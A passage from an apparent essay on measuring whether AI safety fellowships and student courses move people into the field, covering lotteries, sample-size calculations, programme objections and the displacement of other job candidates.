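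Programmes with much more at stake for students have used randomisation too. Haushofer and Nerland report early results from a trial of Malengo, a charity that helps Ugandan school-leavers study in Germany. In their first year, those it helped earned $843 a month more than the comparison group, after adjusting for prices. Malengo aims to reduce poverty, so the trial doesn't show whether teaching people about AI risk works. But if it is acceptable to decide by chance who gets help to study abroad, it is hard to argue that places on a six-week discussion course are too important to allocate by lottery.

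### How many people a study needs

Suppose a quarter of applicants would enter the field without the programme. A standard rule of thumb gives the smallest gap that a study would detect four times out of five, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm. With n people in each group, it is:

gap = 2.8 × √(2 × 0.25 × 0.75 ÷ n)

| People in each group | Smallest gap the study would usually detect |
|---|---|
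| 30 | 31 percentage points |
| 100 | 17 points |
| 500 | 8 points |

The rule is slightly optimistic for small groups, and a fuller calculation gives about 34 points for 30 people and 18 for 100. Fodor and Tidmarsh suggested that a larger conference could randomise about 60 borderline applicants, with 30 in each group. Such a study could reliably detect an effect only if the event more than doubled the share of people entering the field.

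Real effects are probably much smaller. By BlueDot's count, about 6% of the people in its 2022 course who weren't already in the field entered it because of the course, and another 26% entered it after already planning to. If both figures are right, a trial would have needed roughly 850 people in each group to detect the effect. The 2022 course was far too small for such a trial, but BlueDot has since trained thousands of people and could run one across several rounds of the course.

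Regression discontinuity needs more people than a lottery because admission depends on scores, which makes the effect of admission hard to separate from that of the scores. If scores follow a bell curve with the cut-off in the middle, it needs about 2.75 times as many people, or 275 in each group instead of 100. It may need more in practice, because applicants who score far from the cut-off provide little information about outcomes near it.

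A study also needs more people when the two groups' experiences are more alike. If half of the rejected applicants join an equally good fellowship, the gap in the groups' average outcomes is half as large, and detecting it takes about four times as many people. The same happens if half of those offered a place never turn up.

### Objections from the programmes

Most fellowships are too small for a study of their own. LASR Labs takes 12 to 16 people at a time, and ARENA takes 30. The auditor therefore wants programmes to combine their data. If ten fellowships each supplied data on 15 people who just got in and 15 who just missed out, each group would have 150 people, enough to detect a gap of about 14 points. The result would be an average for all ten, so it couldn't show which fellowships worked best. Programmes would also have to score applicants consistently. One commenter with experience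 of technical hiring described a recruitment round that failed because panel members had different ideas of what made a strong candidate, which wasn't apparent from the final scores.

Another objection is that borderline applicants are the wrong people to study. A commenter who had worked on ML4Good's admissions said that the organisation runs a 15-person bootcamp mainly for the best three, who may achieve more than the other 12 combined. A near-miss study would leave those three out. The auditor replied that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so a programme may make the most difference to people near the cut-off.

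That is a good answer if success means getting a job, but it's weaker if success means founding an organisation. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, says Apollo Research would not exist without MATS. He might have found a job in AI safety without the fellowship, but that wouldn't have replaced Apollo. Studying borderline applicants would help a funder decide whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60. The auditor accepts that it couldn't show whether the funder should close the programme.

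Kidd objected mainly to a lottery, which another commenter had proposed. He expects AGI within a few years and thinks every intake of MATS matters. Its mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and strong mentors are much rarer than strong applicants, so giving a mentor a slightly weaker fellow could waste MATS's scarcest resource. He added that the most valuable results take 6 to 18 months to appear. The auditor answered that the urgency was a reason to study past applicants, since no mentor would have to accept someone they hadn't chosen.

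The auditor is right about this. Kidd's reasons for avoiding a lottery don't apply to looking up the careers of people who applied two years ago. MATS could also run a very small lottery without upsetting its mentors, by asking each one whether they had two candidates they would be equally happy to take.

Commenters also disagreed about whether a lottery would be fair. A very strong applicant could miss an important opportunity, and an attendee of the Melbourne conference warned that rejection can make people feel unimportant and drift away. Another commenter suggested telling everyone about the lottery beforehand and giving those who lost a certificate saying they had met the standard. A lottery run this way seems fair when the programme can't tell the candidates apart, because someone has to miss out anyway.

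Kidd also said that MATS mainly tries to get people into AI safety careers faster. It picks the strongest applicants, even if many would have entered the field eventually. The auditor pointed out that speed is easier to measure than a permanent change of career. A study could record when each person started their first job in the field. If 60% of fellows and 40% of near misses had such jobs after six months, but 70% of both did after two years, the fellowship would have helped people enter the field sooner without increasing how many entered it.

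Kidd reported that Coefficient Giving had carried out several detailed investigations of MATS but never published them, and thought it had probably done the same for other large grantees. He would prefer a capable independent evaluator, but doubts that many exist with enough knowledge of AI safety. Evaluating the research takes such knowledge, but counting who has a job takes much less. Other commenters wanted the funder to publish its analyses so that others could check them and programmes could learn from one another.

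Coefficient Giving ran a funding round for organisations that help people into careers with high social impact, in fields such as global health and climate as well as catastrophic risk. Its *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) reports that the 474 applicants monitored their results in widely differing ways, and that Coefficient Giving is considering a project to set clearer standards. The funder judged some of the programmes by how many career changes they could bring about for a given cost, so it has good reason to want everyone to count career changes in the same way. It could also offer to pay for comparison groups.

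### Whether someone else would have taken the job

Even a perfect trial measures only a programme's effect on its participants. Suppose a fellowship gets 20 people into jobs they would not have had without it, but employers would otherwise have filled 15 of those jobs with equally good candidates. The trial would correctly measure 20 extra placements. The field would have gained only five people if the 15 displaced candidates left AI safety, but 20 if they all found other jobs in it that would have stayed empty.

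Displacement is most likely where there are many qualified applicants for each job. Kairos and Constellation expected 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows in 2026, about as many people as BlueDot estimates work in the field full-time. Some of the fellows aren't looking for a job yet, but the field would still have to grow extremely fast to employ them all. Kairos and Constellation already think additional researchers bring smaller benefits than they used to, especially those outside the top 10%.

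John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders for MATS in late 2025. They said the shortage of supervisors limits junior hiring even where there is money for it. Some larger organisations had the capacity to grow but couldn't get approval for new posts. If employers have room for only a few juniors, improving one candidate's chances will often reduce another's.

But taking a job that someone else wanted can still be useful. The participant may be better at it. Teichman's interviewees also relied heavily on recommendations from people who had worked closely with a candidate, and a fellowship gives a mentor several months to form an opinion. The mentor's recommendation can save an employer time or prevent a bad hire, even if the number of researchers stays the same. Participants who start organisations can also create jobs, though their organisations will compete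 with others for money and senior staff.

Employers are the best source of evidence on whether a new hire adds to the workforce or displaces another candidate. The auditor suggests asking a hiring manager, at the time of the hire, who else was in the final group and what the organisation would have done if the successful candidate hadn't applied. The manager may exaggerate how special that candidate was, so it would be better for the manager to record, before making the offer, how close the finalists were. Employers could also say how long jobs stay open, how often they have to advertise again and why searches fail. If research jobs fill within weeks and several finalists would have been acceptable, most research placements probably displace someone. If management jobs stay open for months, a new manager is more likely to add to the workforce.

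Almost nobody has collected this evidence. The auditor found that 80,000 Hours had come closest, by identifying 15 cases in which an organisation hired someone it wasn't otherwise considering. This makes it more likely that 80,000 Hours' recommendation changed who was hired, but doesn't show how good the next candidate was. A programme that places 20 people a year could ask all 20 employers about the next candidate in an afternoon.

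### What a student group can do

A student group that admits nearly everyone has no narrowly rejected applicants to compare with its members. It also can't learn much by comparing members with students who never applied, because the members were more interested to begin with. *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive* explains that the group didn't try to measure engagement among rejected applicants because the course itself made people more engaged and rejection might make applicants less willing to get involved. A fair comparison needs an outcome that is open to everyone, such as a test, an application to another programme or a job.

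The easiest experiment is to vary when people start. Suppose 60 students apply for a course and the organisers can teach 30 each term. They could draw lots for the autumn places and guarantee the others a place in the spring, leaving students who are about to graduate out of the draw. In December, before the spring course begins, all 60 would take the same short written test. If marks typically vary by about two points out of ten, the organisers could detect a gain of roughly 1.4 points. Testing everyone in September as well would let them detect a somewhat smaller gain. The experiment wouldn't measure long-term effects on careers, because by summer both halves would have taken the course.

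Detecting an effect on careers takes far more students. Georgia Tech's group had 244 applicants for 80 places in autumn 2025. If it had filled every place by lottery, and 5% of the applicants it turned away had later entered the field, nearly 18% of participants would have had to enter it for the difference to be reliably detectable. Few introductory courses are likely to have such a large effect.

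A group can more easily test a single step after the course. It could choose 30 of 60 graduates at random and invite each of them to a one-to-one about applying to SPAR. The others could still have one if they asked. Three months later, the group would count how many from each half had applied. If 25% of the others applied, about 60% of those invited would need to apply for a trial this small to be likely to detect the difference. A personal invitation and help with the form could plausibly have an effect that large. The result would help organisers decide whether four one-to-ones a week are a good use of their time.

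Kairos could run the same test in 20 groups at once. With 15 students in each half of each group, each side would have 300 people, enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. Kairos also plans to fund regional organisers. If it can't hire them all at once, it could draw lots to decide which groups get one first and compare those groups with the ones still waiting. Students in the same group tend to resemble one another, so this would take more people than drawing lots for individual students. But it would be one of the few ways to find out whether paid support helps a volunteer group, and the other groups would have to wait only a year for their organiser.
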